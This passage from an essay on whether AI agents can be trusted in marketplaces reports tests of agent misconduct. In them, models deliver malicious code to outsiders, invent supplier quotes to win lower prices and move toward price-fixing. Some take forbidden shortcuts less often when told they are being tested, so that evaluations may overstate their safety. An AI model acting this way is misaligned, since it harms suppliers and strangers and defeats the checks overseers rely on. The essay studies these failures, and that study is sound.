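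The researchers then added a section to the summary that said not to attack, and the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The explicit ban worked far better than evidence of harm did, which is a point in favor of written limits even where no software enforces them. But a 12% failure rate is still alarming for such a clear ban.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked after saying, when asked directly, that an attack would hurt real people. Interviewing an agent about its principles would therefore be nearly worthless as an entry check. Mythos 5 also tended to find bad reasons to believe that its target was simulated. For example, it concluded that the project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants.

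A larger test placed eight models in 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
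| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 was the only one of the eight that never even developed and tested an attack on an outsider. OpenAI's models got worse from GPT-5.5 to Astra.

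GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, like an agent whose bank declines the charge, while Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack out of bounds. A trading partner that saw only the outcomes couldn't tell the two apart, but if the obstacles disappeared, only GPT-5.5 would be likely to start attacking. The researchers could tell them apart because they could read the models' written reasoning, which may not always reflect what drives the behavior.

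The two sets of tests also give different results about which models are trustworthy. Astra never lied to a supplier, yet it attacked outsiders in about a third of the exercises. Opus 5.5 attacked nobody but invented quotes. In the filter model, an agent is either constrained or not, but these results suggest that the same AI model can keep one kind of rule and break another. A certificate earned in hacking exercises would therefore be weak evidence of how an agent bargains. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that they have no evidence about behavior outside such exercises.

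### Models that recognize the test

Anthropic's newer models may have improved less than their results suggest. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct only 2% of the time, and the later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at spotting the test. Astra is also hard to judge because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may not have believed that anyone could get hurt.

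One experiment directly measured the effect of recognizing a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered only this task, and the author calls it tentative.

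Those rates show what recognition would do to a real entry check. Suppose half of all applicants behave like Fable 5.2 on that task and the other half keep the rules in 95% of trials. The marketplace runs ten independent trials and admits only agents that pass them all:

| How the marketplace runs the trials | Rule-keepers admitted | Agents like Fable 5.2 admitted | Rule-keepers' share afterward |
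|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 60% | 48% | 55% |
| Unannounced | 60% | 1.6% | 97% |

Unannounced trials would work extremely well here, but they would turn away four in ten agents that follow the rules. A marketplace could hide the trials among real orders, as retailers do with mystery shoppers. An agent that can tell a planted listing from a real one would get around this too, and models are getting better at telling the difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped what Mythos 5.2 did in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5.

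Suspicion can also make a model worse at its job. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 remembered reading the paper on the vending-machine test and took supplier bankruptcies for traps and complaints for exam questions. It placed small orders, missed wholesale prices and finished twelfth. An agent that treated real suppliers this way would annoy them and lose its owner money.

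### Whether customers pay for trustworthy models

Optimists reply that developers don't need trading partners to demand good behavior, because developers' own customers will pay for it. A business that gives an agent its credit card and supplier list wants an agent that won't embarrass the company, so on this view developers who train for that will win customers.

Developers advertise as if trust sells. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the company's most aligned and tells customers they can delegate to it with greater confidence. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. AISI's exercises ranked the two models in the opposite order, with rates of 7% for Sol and 32% for Astra. The tests differ, and Astra's suspicions make AISI's result harder to interpret, but a customer looking for the more trustworthy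 model would struggle to tell which one it was.

Evidence that customers choose on this basis is scarce. The payments company Ramp estimates which models businesses use from the card bills of 70,000 companies. Willison (2026) quotes its breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026, in which Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% and Fable 5 for 8%. Willison attributes Fable 5's lower popularity to its higher price. The figures are also compatible with a preference for trustworthy models, since Opus 4.8 was more honest with suppliers. A study like the eBay postcard experiment, in which buyers paid 8% more to an established seller, would be much better evidence, but no comparable figure seems to have been published for AI models.

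Even strong demand from customers would reward only some kinds of honesty, because the person who pays for an agent wants it to be honest with her. When Opus 5.5 used a fake quote to get a $1.00 price from a new supplier, its owner stood to save $350 on a thousand sodas compared with the $1.35 the agent had been paying elsewhere. She might object on principle or for fear of being caught, but the supplier bears the cost and has no say in which model she buys.

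Price-fixing is different, because it can bring the owner fines and lawsuits. Opus 5 identified a scheme as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved toward similar coordination. A corporate customer would have good reason to avoid that model. Opus 5.5 refuses to collude but still lies to suppliers, roughly as one would expect if developers first fixed the faults that hurt their customers. That is only one model, though, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for the change.

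So the reply works best for loyalty to the user and for obeying laws that expose her to penalties. Honesty toward suppliers and care for strangers depend more on pressure from others. A supplier could apply some of that pressure by refusing to match any quote the agent can't document. This would have protected the supplier that matched the fake soda price, even if it didn't know what sort of agent it was dealing with.
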